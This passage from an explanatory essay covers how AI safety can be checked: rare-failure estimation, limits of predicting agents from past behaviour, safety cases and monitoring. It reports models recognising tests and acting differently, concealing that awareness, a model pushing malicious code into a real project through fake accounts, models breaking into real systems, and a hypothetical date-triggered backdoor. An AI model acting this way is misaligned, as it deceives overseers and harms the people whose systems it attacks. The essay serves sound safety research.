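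Plain sampling cannot estimate a probability far below one over the number of samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the estimate is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Research on better methods is called low probability estimation. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes an experiment on transformers with one to four layers, in which the "catastrophe" was the model choosing an arbitrary word, such as "tree", as its most likely next token. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the true probabilities, measured over a billion runs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A method that split the model's internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different runs did better than plain sampling. Methods that steered the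 search toward inputs more likely to produce the chosen word did better still, without analyzing the internal state.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a model has to pass nine levels to reach the bad output, and one run in ten gets from each level to the next, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹, but each step is easy to measure.

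Hilton cares about such tiny probabilities mainly because they may rise sharply under distribution shift. He imagines a model that checks whether it is 2032 yet, behaves perfectly if it isn't, and does something entirely different if it is. It would be hard to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but a tester could randomize details such as the president's name, so that a few of the resulting papers might convince the model, and then estimate the probability of the bad behavior over all of them. The tester would still have to think of varying the date, and Hilton agreed, when an audience member asked, that the tester has to come up with plausible situations.

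### What past behavior leaves undetermined

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer could predict about an agent in new conditions from its past behavior alone. Their assumptions are generous:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and always chooses whatever that model predicts will turn out best.
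- In the conditions where people observed it, the model predicts the effects of every decision correctly.
- The observers know how often each outcome follows each decision, and what the agent is trying to achieve.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A hidden factor affects both the patients' blood pressure and their recovery. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Treatment A works for all of these patients, and B works for half. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

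The drug changes nothing for the 40% who were at that level anyway. Nobody has seen what the treatments would do for the other 60% at that level, so the AI's model could predict anything about them. It could therefore predict that A would work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues wrote out two complete models that fit the data equally well. In one, A would work for 80% of patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The observers therefore cannot know which treatment the AI will choose.

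They can rule out a choice only if its best case is worse than another's worst case. For this example, they could rule out B only if

S(A) > S(B) + U

where S is the share of all patients who were at the new level and recovered with that treatment, and U is the share who were at other levels. Here 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. If 90% of patients had been at the new level, with S(A) at 0.8 and S(B) at 0.2, the observers could have been certain that the AI would not choose B, because 0.8 is more than 0.2 + 0.1. Bellot and colleagues proved that no weaker condition would do.

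Past behavior is a good guide to an agent's decisions under new conditions only when those conditions were already common. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observers don't know how, they cannot rule out any decision, no matter how much data they have. The same is true if the agent's real goal might be unrelated to the one they measured. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, as does partial knowledge of its model's structure, such as which variables have no hidden common cause.

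The theorem makes Cox's worry about predictions for changed conditions precise, but like the classical bounds on generalization, it covers the worst case and does not show that such predictions usually fail. Training might almost never produce most of the internal models that fit the data, in which case an AI would be more predictable than the theorem guarantees. But a developer would need to know which internal models training favors to rely on this, and no amount of testing under the old conditions can reveal that.

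### When a model can tell a test from use

If a model can distinguish tests from real use, then real use is a condition that its tests never cover, even though the safety claim is about real use. People often behave differently when they are being watched, as drivers do with an examiner in the car, but this problem is fairly new in software.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one of its reports, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. On the most pessimistic reading, only the other 4% are evidence about ordinary use. Ten thousand tests without a failure would then count as only 400, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, or up to 7.5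 million failures in a billion uses.

That reading is probably too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The important question is how much the suspicion changes its behavior, and there is little public evidence on that for the newest models. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema's blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) complains that the company gave almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. For earlier models, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that covert misbehavior became more common when researchers removed the awareness and less common when they added it. A model's silence also doesn't show that it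 is unaware of a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating a real situation as simulated. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. Failing a test therefore counts heavily against a model, whatever it believed, while passing is weaker evidence of safety if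 the model may have recognized the test.

Newer models did better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Either cause would produce the same test results but lead to very different behavior outside the test.

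### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Since no single kind of evidence covers every step of the argument, developers combine several.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests | Failures are uncommon in cases like these | Use differs from the tests |
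| Estimates of rare failures | Failures stay rare over many more cases of the same kind | Queries come from a new source |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | The model could not do the harm even if it tried | It hides an ability or gains one later |
| Internal evidence | The model will work the same way in new conditions | The explanation is wrong or incomplete |
| Gradual release with monitoring | Failures in real use are rare, or someone catches them | Failures go unnoticed or are irreversible |

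Tests of ability avoid part of the problem that arises when models recognize they are being tested. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out its own situation and get around oversight. A model that fails very likely could not scheme successfully against its developers, whatever its inclinations. This argument worked for the Gemini models of the time, but it no longer applies once models start to pass, and recognizing a test is already a sign of situational awareness.

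Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate case. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, one of which is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in all situations is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges that each line alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Another claim is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic might have missed. One listed limitation is that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

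The combined strength of the four lines of evidence depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each independently halved the probability of hidden misalignment, together they would cut it to a sixteenth. But if models can hide misalignment from tests, earlier models may have done so too, and the company's good experience with them would be weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in software. Engineers had hoped to achieve very high reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program, but in experiments the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

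### Understanding, monitoring, or neither

Some researchers think behavioral tests will soon be inadequate unless testers can also look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals and may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control without it. The theorem supports this view in principle, since knowing an agent's internal structure narrows what it might do. Hilton's example does too, because someone who found the part of the network that checks the date could remove it without guessing what would trigger it. In practice, tools for examining a model's internals have a mixed record at prediction, and their explanations cover only small parts of large models. At present these tools can add evidence to a safety case or expose a mistake in one, but if developers had to understand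 a model fully before releasing it, they could not release any.

The main alternative is to release a model gradually and watch what it does. This addresses step 3 directly, because the evidence comes from real use. By the end of 2026, combining tests with monitoring was standard practice. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes OpenAI as running fixed tests, monitoring models during training and internal use, and using other AI agents to look for misbehavior.

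The same arithmetic applies to gradual release. If a model gets through a million real uses without a failure and its developer expands to another ten million, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 11 chance of getting through those without a failure. If each stage instead doubled the total number of uses, the chance would be 1 in 2 at every stage. Gradual release works by letting failures happen while they are still few, so it depends on each failure being small enough to survive and on somebody noticing it.

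Harmful behavior can be hard to notice even when it has been recorded. After Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, it learned of a fourth in August 2026. That case dated from January and was in a set of records the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Few other industries could check their records so thoroughly, but the models in these cases had believed they were in a simulation and had little reason to hide anything. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report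 that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A more pessimistic view is that neither approach will be enough for much stronger systems. A monitor may be less capable than the system it watches, and a developer cannot learn from a first failure that is beyond repair. Optimists can reply that developers will reach such systems in small steps, so that most of the evidence from each system carries over to the next. Engineers build trust in bridges and engines this way, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it works as well for software, where a small change can have large effects and there is often no equivalent of making a beam twice as thick as necessary. Anthropic's report also lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

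The pessimists' argument is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could validate complex software to the standard such uses require, and no method described here has changed this for AI. Many other uses have a much lower standard. Littlewood and Strigini's example was robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Developers can also make a safety case easier to defend by limiting what the system can access, so that it needs to be right less often.
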